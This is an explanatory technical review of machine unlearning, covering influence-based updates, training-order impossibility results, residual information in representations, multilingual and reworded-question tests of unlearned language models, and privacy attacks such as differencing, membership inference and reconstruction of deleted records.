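Retraining needs ∇L_R alone to be zero. If this gradient changes roughly in proportion to the weights, the required move is

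θ_retrained − θ ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) · H⁻¹∇L_F(θ)

where H is the Hessian of L_R, the matrix of its second derivatives. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026) derive this formula in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*. It works perfectly for the one-weight model if training continues to the minimum. The best weight for the values 2 and 10 is 6. With ρ = ½, H = 1 and a gradient of 6 − 10 = −4, the move is −4, which lands exactly on the retrained weight of 2. When there is a single minimum and training reaches it, the path no longer matters.

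The formula also accounts for the curvature of L_R, which gradient ascent ignores. Suppose the curvature is 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, and the forget gradient is 1 along both. Gradient ascent moves the model equally far in both directions. Retraining moves it 100 times as far along the flat direction as along the steep one, because moving along the flat direction increases L_R much less.

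Deep networks do not meet the formula's assumptions. Training usually stops before an exact minimum, and retraining may end in a different region. The Hessian may also have directions with zero curvature, in which case it has no inverse, or negative curvature, along which the formula leads towards a peak. Developers therefore usually add a constant to every curvature before inverting. With a constant of 1, the factor for the flat direction in the example falls from 10 to 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91, so the update makes only 9% of the required move. Wu and colleagues also cite findings that influence estimates for deep networks are fragile and depend on how the inverse is approximated.

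Certified versions add noise to hide the remaining error, which could otherwise identify the deleted record.

Wu and colleagues used the same formula less directly, altering training images along directions derived from it and then briefly updating a CIFAR-10 classifier. In all three runs, the updated classifier failed their test for direct deletion and was further from retraining than two existing methods. They also found that the public code they started from left the labels unchanged, because the intended changes were too small for the computer's number format. The experiment covers only random deletions and does not test updating the weights directly.

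### Records that are harder to remove

Some forget sets are much harder to remove than others. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) links this difficulty to how strongly the model memorised the deleted records and how much they overlap with the retain set in the network's internal representations (entanglement).

A method can succeed on a record with a memorisation score near zero by doing very little. Unlearning a highly memorised record requires a large change in the model's answer on that record and small changes almost everywhere else. According to *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025), approximate methods are substantially less successful on such records. One remedy is to divide the forget set into groups with similar scores and unlearn each group separately, but calculating the scores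 takes a lot of computation.

Targeted changes are difficult when the model's representations of deleted and retained data are entangled. If a deleted photo activates nearly the same features as many retained photos, raising the loss on the deleted photo tends to raise it on the retained ones too. Training on the retained photos to repair this then restores what the method had just removed.

In language models, too, some samples are harder to unlearn than others. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) uses a model's internal circuits to predict which ones. Across five methods, forget sets chosen to be hard lowered unlearning effectiveness by 14.1 points, and sets chosen to be easy raised it by 3.3.

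### The same data in a different order

Developers usually train language models in stages, for example on general text, then on instructions, then on refusals of dangerous requests. Yu and colleagues show that the order of these stages can make it impossible to guarantee that local unlearning is equivalent to retraining. They define local unlearning as any method that uses only gradients computed on the forget set. They count an unlearned model as equivalent if the mean squared distance between its predictions and those of one retrained model is at most a tolerance τ.

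#### The theorem

The theorem concerns linear regression with two training sets, A and B. Each stage minimises

‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²

where X and y are that stage's inputs and true values. The second term keeps the weights near θ_prev, the result of the previous stage, so the order matters. One model trains on A and then B, the other on B and then A. Both then unlearn the same k records by gradient ascent on the squared loss.

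Let Δ₀ be the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning. Each ascent step adds (2η/k)X_Uᵀ(X_Uθ − y_U) to the weights, where X_U and y_U are the deleted records' inputs and values. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels y_U, so after t steps the difference is

Δ_t = (I + M)ᵗΔ₀,  with M = (2η/k)X_UᵀX_U

In directions that the deleted inputs do not touch, the difference stays the same. In the others, it grows by a fixed factor at every step. If that factor is 1.1, a difference of 0.01 exceeds 1 after 50 steps. Yu and colleagues prove that, for data from continuous distributions, the initial difference has a part in these growing directions with probability one, and that a large enough test set reveals it. After some number of steps, the distance between the two models' predictions is therefore at least

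C · (1 + r)²ᵗ

for some positive constants C and r. If both models were within τ of the same retrained model, they could be at most 4τ apart. Once the bound exceeds 4τ, at least one of them must fail.

The theorem guarantees failure only after enough steps. Unlimited gradient ascent on a squared loss usually ruins a model regardless of its training history, so the proof alone is weak evidence about a method that stops early.

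#### Experiments with Llama and Qwen

Yu and colleagues studied short unlearning runs in five language models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model in four stages: following instructions, facts about TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics from the GSM8K data set, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set, and their stage came first, second, third or last while the other three stayed in the same order.

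Each model then went through one pass of unlearning with three local methods. One was gradient ascent. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) minimises

−(2/β) · log s(−β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)))

where π(y|x) is the model's probability of giving the unwanted answer y to question x, π₀ is the same probability before unlearning, s is the logistic function and β is a constant. The push weakens as the answer becomes less likely, which makes collapse slower than under plain ascent. SimNPO leaves out π₀.

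Training order affected how much unlearning changed each model's accuracy on the mathematics test. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest of the four changes, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 46.6 | 59.2 | 26.2 |
| Llama 8B | 12.1 | 20.5 | 5.7 |
| Llama 13B | 24.1 | 23.8 | 25.7 |
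| Qwen 1.5B | 57.2 | 83.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 28.4 | 27.0 | 44.0 |

The spread was more than 20 points in 13 of the 15 cases. Part of it may have existed before unlearning, since models with different histories start with different accuracies. But some pairs of Llama models that began with nearly identical predictions on the relevant prompts also diverged. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with different random seeds only for the smaller models, because fine-tuning one 14B model took about a day on four H100 processors. They did not compare the results with retrained models, so the experiment shows that order matters but not which order brings a model closest to retraining.

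In 13 of the 15 cases, unlearning was slowest when the model had learned the refusals last. Order also affected how far forgetting spread to other wordings. In a separate test, a 3B Llama model learned a refusal and two wordings of an unsafe answer, in each of the six possible orders, and then unlearned one of the wordings. The other wording also became less likely, but only in the two orders that began with the unlearned wording.

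#### What the result leaves open

Yu and colleagues conclude that a local unlearning method cannot be both independent of the training history and equivalent to retraining. If the history is unknown, developers can give up locality and use retained data, although the amount needed may grow with the variety of the data, or they can give up retraining as the target and measure the effects of unlearning in other ways. The result does not cover methods that use the retain set, training procedures designed for later deletion such as SISA, or certified methods with stronger access to the data or model.

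Yoon and colleagues argue that the difficulty of matching retraining does not justify redefining the target of unlearning. A developer who cannot retrain a large model can justify a substitute reference or claim a different result, such as that the model no longer discloses certain text, but neither makes the deletion equivalent to retraining. Their objection seems right for deletion requests, since the difficulty of removing a record's influence does not change what the person asked for.

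A method that sees only the model and the forget set can fail when the order of training changes, and also when different data sets produce the same model. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) consider the second case in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*. Suppose a learner stores only the smallest positive example it has seen. The data sets {3, 4} and {3, 9} both give the model 3. After 3 is deleted, retraining gives 4 for the first and 9 for the second, but the unlearning method receives the same model and forget set in both cases, so it cannot come close to both answers.

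Such a method, which unlearns without the training data, can succeed only if the model stores information that ordinary training discards. When this type of learner is trained on n examples drawn from N possible values, the ordinary model holds about log(N/n) bits about its data. Radić and colleagues prove that supporting deletions of up to m records takes at least on the order of m · log(N/n) bits. With a million possible values and 1,000 examples, the ordinary model needs about 10 bits, while one that can handle 100 deletions needs at least on the order of 1,000. A model designed to unlearn this way may therefore have to memorise more of its training data.

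## Information that remains behind matching outputs

The earlier layers of an image classifier turn an image into a representation, a list of internal activations, and the final layer turns that representation into a score for each class. An unlearning method can correct the model's outputs by changing only the final layer, and then the earlier layers keep everything they learned from the forget set. People who can only query the model may never notice, but anyone with a copy of the weights, such as an auditor or a user of an openly released model, can read the activations or train a new final layer on them.

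### The same answers from different representations

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove that a model can give the same outputs as a retrained one on all the training data and still represent the deleted records differently. Let h(x) be the representation of an input x and W the weights of the final layer, so that the scores are Wh(x). If z is a nonzero list of activations with Wz = 0, then

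W(h(x) + z) = Wh(x) + Wz = Wh(x)

If we add z to a retrained model's representation of every deleted record but no retained one, those representations shift while all the scores stay the same.

Suppose a network has three activations. Its score for "cat" is the first plus the third, and its score for "dog" is the second plus the third. If a retrained model represents a deleted photo as (2, 1, 0), the scores are 2 and 1. A second model whose activations differ by z = (1, 1, −1) represents the photo as (3, 2, −1) and produces the same scores. But anyone who reads the third activation can tell the two models apart.

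Such a z exists whenever a network has more activations before its final layer than it has classes, as Luo and colleagues' pet classifier did. Yong and colleagues call their theorem modest. The theorem shows that a hidden difference is possible, but not that any unlearning method produces one.

In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) built a method called "head distillation". It freezes every layer except the last, then trains the last layer to copy the original model's outputs with the probability of the deleted class set to zero. The earlier layers therefore keep all their information.

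An experiment on CIFAR-10 compared head distillation with five published methods for unlearning one class. All six reduced accuracy on the deleted class to nearly zero. Head distillation came closest to the retrained model on a membership inference attack and second closest on the distance between output probabilities. It took 6.2 seconds, while the others took between three and six and a half minutes.

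Jeon and colleagues then removed the final layer from each model, froze the rest, and trained a new final layer on a random 2% of the original training data, including images of the deleted class. The retrained model's new layer recognised at most 41% of test images from that class. For several unlearning methods, including SalUn and training on random labels, the figure was above 82%.

### Comparing representations with CKA

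Yong and colleagues compare representations with centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

X and Y hold two models' representations of the same images, with one row per image and each column's average subtracted. XXᵀ is a table of how similar the first model's representations are for each pair of images, and YYᵀ is the same for the second model. The numerator multiplies the tables entry by entry and sums the results, and the denominator scales the sum to lie between 0 and 1.

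With a single activation per image, CKA is the squared correlation between the two models' activations. Suppose one model gives four photos the activations 1, 1, −1 and −1, and another gives them −2, −2, 2 and 2. Both models group the first two photos together and the last two together, so CKA is 1. If the second model gives 1, −1, 1 and −1 instead, it groups the photos differently and CKA is 0. CKA depends only on how the images relate to one another, so it can compare networks whose individual activations do not correspond.

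In their main experiment, Yong and colleagues deleted all 5,000 training images of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10 and applied seven unlearning methods to a ResNet-18, a widely used image network. They trained ten reference networks without the aeroplanes, which took about one GPU-hour in total, and held out another retrained network as a control. The CKA values below are measured on the deleted images and averaged over the ten references. The last column comes from a test like Jeon and colleagues', in which a new final layer is trained on the full training set, including the aeroplanes.

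| Model | Accuracy on deleted class | CKA with retrained models | Accuracy with a new final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.580 | 98.2% |
| Retrained (control) | 0% | 0.800 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 46.0% |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 70.2% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.630 | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 0.627 | 83.4% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.087 | 74.7% |

SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to disagree with the original on deleted records, matches retraining exactly on forget-set accuracy. Its CKA of 0.517 is far below the range of 0.777 to 0.836 for pairs of retrained models. All seven methods fell outside this range while the control fell inside it, so ordinary variation between training runs does not explain the difference.

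The outputs did not fully match either. A membership inference attack scored 40.2% on SCRUB, 26.3% on the retrained control and 4.9% on SSD, which shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set. The experiment shows that forget-set accuracy does not detect internal differences, but the models' outputs were not identical, as they are in the theorem.

A low CKA shows that a model differs from a retrained one, but it doesn't show that the model still holds information about the deleted class. SCRUB has a lower CKA than the original model, although the original certainly holds more of that information. Damage to a model also lowers CKA. In the experiment, the UNSIR method reduced accuracy on the retained classes to 27.6% and had a CKA of 0.017.

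The new final layers give more direct evidence. SCRUB's reached 46.0%, less than one percentage point above the retrained model's, so a linear layer could extract hardly any more about aeroplanes from SCRUB's representations than from those of a network trained without aeroplanes. The two versions of POUR, a method designed to change representations, were closer to the retrained model than SCRUB was by CKA, but both scored well above the retrained model on this test, POUR-P by 38 points.

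SCRUB's representations differ from those of a retrained model partly because of how SCRUB moved the representations of retained images. Yong and colleagues measured how far and in which direction each method moved the average representation from its position in the original model. For the deleted class, SCRUB moved it in almost the same direction as retraining, with a cosine of 0.925 (1 means an identical direction). For the retained classes, the cosine was −0.280, so SCRUB moved it partly in the opposite direction, and more than four times as far as retraining did.

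Yong and colleagues found similar mismatches on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, in a larger ResNet and in a vision transformer, but they compared each of these models with only one retrained network. SCRUB failed the accuracy test on CIFAR-100 with the larger ResNet, which still classified 67.8% of the deleted images correctly after unlearning.

### Relearning from five images

If an unlearned network still has most of what it needs to recognise aeroplanes, a few examples may restore the ability. In a relearning test, the evaluator fine-tunes the unlearned model on some of the deleted records and measures how quickly its performance returns. Yong and colleagues used five aeroplane images and counted how many passes over them the model needed before it recognised 90% of the aeroplanes in the test data.

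| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on the other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | Not reached | Not applicable |

Fine-tuning on five images of one class pushes a model towards assigning every image to that class, and a model that calls every image an aeroplane recognises 100% of aeroplanes. SCRUB was the fastest to recognise 90% of aeroplanes, but by then it got none of the other classes right, so its speed is not evidence that it recovered anything about aeroplanes.

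SSD and POUR-D are more convincing cases. They reached 90% sooner than any retrained model and could still recognise most images from the other classes. This suggests they kept features for aeroplanes that retraining would not have produced, although each result comes from at most three runs.

A model can relearn a deleted class slowly and still hold information about it. A model unlearned with Amnesiac, a method from 2021, never reached 90% in the time allowed for relearning, yet a new linear final layer trained on its representations of the whole data set recognised 74.7% of the deleted aeroplanes. Ordinary fine-tuning on five images was not enough to use this information.

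### The information difference index

Jeon and colleagues measure how much the intermediate layers reveal about which images belong to the forget set. Let Z be the activations at some layer, and let Y be 1 for images in the forget set and 0 for the rest. The mutual information I(Z; Y) is the amount that Z reveals about Y. Nobody can calculate it directly for hundreds of activations, so they train a small "critic" to estimate it:

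1. Freeze the network up to the chosen layer.
2. Reset the later layers to random weights and use them as the critic f, which turns the activations z into a vector f(z).
3. Add two trainable vectors, g(1) for the forget set and g(0) for the retain set.
4. Train f and g to make the product f(z) · g(y) large when y is the correct label for z and small when it is not.

For a batch of K images, the estimate is the average over images k of

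log [ exp(f(z_k) · g(y_k)) / ((1/K) Σ_j exp(f(z_k) · g(y_j))) ]

If the activations contain no information about the forget set, the critic's estimate is at most zero. If half the batch comes from the forget set and the critic separates the halves perfectly, each fraction is close to 2 and the estimate is log 2, or one bit.

Even a retrained model's layers reveal something, because images of a deleted class look different from other images. The information difference index (IDI) therefore subtracts the retrained model's value:

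IDI = Σ (I_unlearned − I_retrained) / Σ (I_original − I_retrained)

The sums cover only the last few blocks of layers because the original and retrained models barely differ in the earlier ones. Suppose the estimates for two blocks are 0.44 and 0.42 in the original model, 0.40 and 0.34 in the retrained one, and 0.42 and 0.37 in the unlearned one. The index is (0.02 + 0.03)/(0.04 + 0.08), or about 0.42. A value of 1 means the unlearned model's layers reveal as much as the original model's, and 0 means they reveal as much as the retrained model's.

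Jeon and colleagues tested whole-class deletion on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the deletion of 5,000 random images from CIFAR-10:

| Method | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-10, random images | ImageNet, five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head distillation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SalUn | 0.936 | 0.861 | 0.343 |
| Random labels | 0.830 | 0.084 | 1.002 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.671 | −0.069 | 0.102 |
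| Gradient ascent | 0.334 | 0.924 | 0.328 |
| SCRUB | −0.056 | 0.322 | 0.517 |

None of these methods is close to zero in all three columns, and a good result on one task is a poor guide to the others. SCRUB's value for one CIFAR-10 class agrees with Yong and colleagues' finding that a new final layer could extract hardly any more information from a SCRUB model than from a retrained one. But on ImageNet, about half of the excess information remained. For random CIFAR-10 images, both the index and Zhang and colleagues' test for statistical dependence put training on random labels much closer to retraining than SalUn is.

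Changing more layers can remove more of the information. For one CIFAR-10 class, fine-tuning only the last five layers gave an index of 0.675, while fine-tuning the last ten gave −0.060. On ImageNet, the five-layer version nearly matched retraining on a membership inference attack (10.2% versus 9.4%), but its index was 0.701.

Jeon and colleagues' own method, COLA, scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on the three tasks, with a modified version used for random images. They designed COLA to remove the kind of information that the index measures, so this was not an independent test.

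An index of zero does not prove that a model matches retraining. A network with random weights scored −1.28 on CIFAR-10, so a method that keeps some information about the forget set and damages the network elsewhere could score near zero. An excess in one block can also cancel a shortfall in another. And the estimate is a lower bound on the mutual information, so a better critic might give a higher estimate.

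Most of these experiments delete a whole class, which is easier to test than a single deletion request. After the company deletes its ordinary cat photo, a new final layer will still classify the photo as a cat, even on a network retrained without it. For the mislabelled photo, an evaluator would have to check whether the new layer predicts "chair" and repeat the test on networks trained without the photo. Yong and colleagues say their method would need a new set of retrained models for each such deletion, and a measure suited to individual records.

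### Changing the questions to a language model

Information that a language model seems to have forgotten when asked one set of questions may still affect its answers to another. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, tested this with translations of TOFU's questions about invented authors. They made Llama 3 and two other models unlearn 20 authors in one language, then asked about those authors in other languages. Their method, UNLEARN, finds the part of the weights that encodes the targeted facts and subtracts it.

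They measured forget quality, the p-value from a comparison with a model that never trained on the deleted authors, and counted values above 0.1 as successful forgetting. The results for Llama 3 were:

| Language of the questions | No unlearning | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.257 | 0.002 |
| Spanish | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.197 | 0.00004 |
| Italian | 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.249 | 0.0000009 |
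| Hindi | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.040 | 0.154 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 0.174 | 0.090 |

After unlearning in English, the model passed in every language except Hindi written in Devanagari. After unlearning in Hindi, it passed only in Hindi. Translation errors probably explain little of this, since bilingual reviewers accepted 96.5% of 400 sampled Hindi translations.

The first result looks more dramatic than it is because of the pass mark. With 400 questions, the p-values imply that the largest difference between the two models' truth ratios, D, was about 0.07 in English and 0.10 in Hindi. Before unlearning, D was about 0.3 in both languages. Unlearning in English therefore removed most of the measurable difference in Hindi as well. Unlearning in Hindi transferred less well, leaving a D of 0.19 for questions in Italian.

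A low forget quality also does not show how a model differs from the reference. The model may still know the deleted facts, or unlearning may have damaged its ability to handle the language. Unlearning in English lowered Llama 3's usefulness score from 0.62 to 0.60 in English but from 0.41 to 0.28 in Hindi, so damage could account for some of the failure in Hindi.

Lizzo and Heck also looked for a cause inside the model. Removing a part of the weights shared by several languages caused forgetting in all of them, while removing a part specific to one language mainly affected that language. This suggests that, at least for the one unlearning method they studied, the model stores a fact partly in a shared form and partly in forms specific to each language.

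A second study used only English but made the questioning harder. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) applied four unlearning methods to a small Llama model to remove information about two of TOFU's authors. Microsoft Research, where some of them work, presented the results in November 2026 in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*. Another language model reworded and reframed the 40 questions about these authors in eight general ways, and revised the attempts that failed. A third model rated how much of the correct answer each response revealed.

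| Method | Forget quality | Responses judged to reveal the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The first three methods looked almost perfect on forget quality, but when tested with harder questions, the resulting models leaked nearly as much as the model without unlearning. This is partly because the forget-quality test can miss large differences when it has only 40 questions. Simply translating the questions into seven other languages produced leaks in only 2.95% of responses. Gupta and colleagues measured those leaks differently, by word overlap, so this rate is not directly comparable to the rate for the harder questions.

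The judge was also unreliable. It agreed with a human on seven of ten hand-checked responses. In two of the other three, the model had invented a wrong answer and the judge counted it as a leak.

### What a retrained model would also recover

Information about deleted data counts as residual only if it exceeds what a retrained model holds, so finding some in a model does not by itself show that unlearning failed. Retrained networks also have features that help them recognise a deleted class, and they can relearn it from a few examples. In Yong and colleagues' experiment, a network retrained without aeroplanes recognised 45% of them when given a new final layer. Part of that ability may have come from earlier training, since the networks started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100.

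Yong and colleagues and Jeon and colleagues also test retrained models, so they can measure this excess. Lizzo and Heck make the comparison using forget quality, which already includes a retrained model as its reference. Gupta and colleagues have such a reference for their forget-quality scores, but they did not apply the harder questioning to a model trained without data on the two authors.

That control matters because some of the answers are easy to guess. In their main example, the unlearned model correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an invented author called Al-Kuwaiti. If a model never trained on the invented authors "revealed" 10% of the answers, NPO would have left about 81% of the excess in place, compared with about 47% if that model revealed 60%. But guessing cannot explain one response from the NPO model, which repeated a long sentence about another author's parents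 word for word.

Recovery tests can also introduce the information they are meant to detect, as fine-tuning on deleted records obviously does. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that many of these tests do this, which makes it hard to tell whether the information was already in the model or came from the test. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) raises a related objection to a popular test that searches for numerical inputs, rather than words, that make a model produce the deleted text. If the search has enough freedom in choosing the inputs, it may supply that text itself.

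A better design is to fine-tune the model on some of the deleted facts and ask about others that can't be inferred from them. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes such a test with pairs of names and birthdays. The researchers trained the pairs into one set of layers, then tried to unlearn them with gradient ascent on different layers. Fine-tuning on some of the pairs brought back others. Because one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, a model that had never seen the remaining pairs could only have guessed.

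## Leakage that exact retraining does not prevent

Retraining equivalence describes only the model released after a deletion, so it does not limit what someone can learn by comparing that model with the original. Anyone who saved the original model's answers can make this comparison, and people who request deletions may want to make it to check that the company complied.

Suppose a clinic publishes that 100 of its patients have a certain illness. Alice asks the clinic to delete her record, and the published count falls to 99. Recounting the remaining records would give the same number, so the update meets the (ε, δ) standard with ε = δ = 0. The new count alone reveals nothing about Alice, but someone who sees both counts and knows that only her record was removed learns that she has the illness. If Bob's record had been removed at the same time, the same drop would show that one of them has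 the illness, but not which one.

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that every definition that perfect retraining satisfies allows this "differencing attack".

### Recognising a deleted record

A classifier's probabilities can give a record away in the same manner. In 2021, Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, published the first study of this kind of leakage. Their attacker can query the original and the unlearned classifier, and wants to know whether a record was in the training data of the first but not of the second. The attack has four steps:

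1. The attacker splits a collection of similar data into two parts and trains a shadow original model on one part.
2. The attacker deletes a single record from that part and retrains, then repeats this with other records to get many shadow unlearned models.
3. The attacker collects both models' probabilities for each deleted record, and for records from the other part, which neither model saw. A second classifier learns to tell the two groups apart.
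4. The attacker queries the company's two models about the target record and gives their answers to this second classifier.

For a decision tree that generalised well, deletion created a membership risk that barely existed before. An ordinary membership attack on the original model had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. The attack that used both the original and retrained models reached 0.89 and made the attacker more confident about membership for 85% of the records.

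In most of these experiments the two models differed by one record, which helps the attacker, but the attack also worked when the owner deleted a group of records or added new ones at the same time. Chen and colleagues tested four defences. Publishing only the highest few probabilities did not stop the attack, even when the owner published just one. The other three worked: differential privacy, temperature scaling (dividing the classifier's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities), and publishing only the predicted label. However, publishing only the label no longer looks safe, because Lu and colleagues' later attack needs only the two models' labels.

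### Reconstructing a deleted record

An attacker who has the weights of both models can sometimes recover the record itself. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, show this for ridge regression. Let X and y hold the features and true values of all the training records, λ the penalty on large weights, and C = XᵀX + λI. The deleted record has features x and value v. The original weights β⁺ and the retrained weights β⁻ then satisfy

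Cβ⁺ = Xᵀy  and  (C − xxᵀ)β⁻ = Xᵀy − vx

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = (v − xᵀβ⁻) · x

The bracket is a single number, the retrained model's error on the deleted record. Unless it is zero, the right side is a multiple of the record's features. The attacker does not know the error, but linear models usually include a constant feature equal to 1, so the attacker can read the error from the entry for that feature. For example, if the left side is (8.4, 7.6, 0.2) for age, weekly working hours and the constant, dividing by 0.2 gives (42, 38, 1), so the deleted person is 42 and works 38 hours a week.

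The attacker does not know C either, which depends on the private data, but can estimate it from public records of the same population. The division cancels any error in the estimate's overall scale. Bertran and colleagues tested this attack on income data from the American Community Survey for three US states, deleting one record at a time and retraining in full. They reconstructed the deleted records almost perfectly. On the same kind of task, Carlini and colleagues' membership attack did little better than guessing, even with 64 shadow models.

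For other losses, the matrix of second derivatives replaces C, and the result approximates the gradient of the deleted record's loss. With several classes, this gradient also reveals the label. Its entry for each class's bias term is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 for the correct class, so only the correct class has a negative entry.

Bertran and colleagues recovered images closely resembling the deleted ones from linear classifiers built on 4,096 fixed random features. These models are weak, with 50.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The evidence covers simple models and one deletion at a time, and the attacker has to know any fixed transformation before the trained layer. *ReTrace* (2026) describes reconstruction attacks on large deep networks, but those attacks exploit traces left by imperfect unlearning, so they are not evidence that exact retraining carries the same risk.

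### Exposing people who did not ask for deletion

Alice may know that deleting her record could reveal it and decide to go ahead, but the deletion can also expose people who stay in the data set and did not make that choice. Suppose five colleagues earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand, and their employer publishes the median, 40. The person who earns 60 then has their record deleted. If the employer takes the lower of the two middle values among the remaining four salaries, the new median is 30, which is another colleague's salary.

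Cohen and colleagues use the median as an example, but they concede that an exact median always reveals somebody's value, so the statistic itself may be the cause of the leakage. They therefore look for a task that an algorithm can carry out with differential privacy as long as nobody deletes anything.

One such task is to estimate how many different values have a number of copies that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Suppose an attacker has contributed six copies of some value and wants to know whether one other person contributed it too. There are six or seven copies, so the remainder is 0 or 1 and the value is not counted either way. The attacker now deletes two copies. Four or five remain, so the remainder is 1 or 2, and the value is counted only if the other person contributed it. Noise can hide a single answer, but the attacker can test many combinations of values by deleting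 more copies. With enough approximate answers, the attacker can use known methods to reconstruct almost all of the other people's data.

This attacker must own far more records than the attack exposes. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues removes that requirement with a more artificial task. The task has a long fixed list of questions about the data, divided into batches, and the number of special marker records determines which batch the algorithm must answer. The attacker owns the markers and deletes them one by one, so the algorithm answers every batch in turn. Each batch of noisy answers is private on its own, but all of them together are not. The number of markers must grow with the size of the data set, but it can grow as slowly as one likes.

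The attack works only if the attacker owns the markers, sees the output after each deletion, and gets reasonably accurate answers every time. The single-batch privacy guarantee also has a larger δ than usual, and a stricter guarantee would require more markers. The theorem shows that a method can match retraining perfectly and still reveal nearly everything, but it does not show that ordinary classifiers leak on this scale, because nobody would train a classifier on this task.

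Cohen and colleagues propose a definition that protects the people who stay. Someone who knows only the first output and the deleted values must be able to simulate all the later outputs. The clinic's count passes because anyone can work out 99 from 100 and Alice's record, but the median fails. An algorithm can publish a noisy total once and then subtract each deleted value exactly, which protects everyone who stays without adding more noise. The definition does not protect Alice, because Cohen and colleagues treat the risk to her as hers to accept.

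#### Finding retained records with two classifiers

For ordinary classifiers, the evidence concerns membership rather than reconstruction. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, consider a user who requests a deletion and then queries the models from before and after it to find out which other records are in the training data. They measure how the probability of a record's correct label changes:

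Δ = p_unlearned(y | x) − p_original(y | x)

A classifier partly memorises its training records, so the probabilities it gives for retained records tend to change little after retraining without the deleted ones. Its predictions on unseen records rely more on what it learned from other data, including the deleted records, so they tend to change more. For example, the probability of "cat" might fall from 0.98 to 0.97 for a retained cat photo and from 0.70 to 0.55 for an unseen one. Xue and colleagues estimated the effect of deleting 5% of a CIFAR-10 classifier's training data and found it was typically smaller on retained images than on unseen ones.

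The attacker converts each change Δ to log((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ)), then uses shadow models to run a likelihood-ratio test. The test is like U-LiRA's, but it uses one pair of normal distributions for all records instead of a pair for each. The attacker needs the probabilities from both models and must know the data distribution, the model architecture, and the training and unlearning procedures, but does not need the weights.

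Xue and colleagues state that two models reveal more than one model does exactly when the change in answer between them is distributed differently for retained and unseen records. This condition is not quite sufficient, because the second model would add nothing if the attacker could predict the change from the original model's answer alone.

Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, found that retained records can become easier to identify even from a single model. They ran an existing membership attack on a network before a deletion and again after full retraining. The table gives the share of retained images that the attack correctly identified as members:

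| Data set | Before deletion | After retraining | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 72.3% | 83.4% | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 90.9% | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.0% | 90.7% | 8.7 |
| CINIC-10 | 76.0% | 82.6% | 6.6 |

One possible reason is that the retrained network has fewer training images and overfits them more. But these are true-positive rates without the matching false-positive rates, so part of the increase could come from the attack labeling more images as members, whether or not they were in the training set.

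Fu and colleagues' own attack compares the models from before and after deletion. A classifier trained on shadow models uses the difference and the sum of the two models' probabilities for a class to sort records into deleted, retained and unseen. After deletion with SISA on Tiny ImageNet, it was right 95.6% of the time, with an F1 score of 94.3% for retained images. The attacker needs probabilities from both models and some shadow data, which may come from a different distribution. The attacker does not need to know the architecture or the unlearning method, and does not choose what the company deletes. Publishing only labels, differential privacy and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, all weakened the attack but made the model somewhat less accurate. Dropout offered the best compromise between privacy and accuracy.

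### Requiring consistency and privacy separately

Three of Cohen's co-authors later argued that unlearning research has combined two different requirements. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues, September 2026) proposes stating them separately. Its setting is an algorithm that receives additions and deletions over T steps and publishes an output aᵢ at each step i.

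- **Privacy.** If two histories differ by a single addition or deletion, the whole output sequences (a₁, …, a_T) must be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable.
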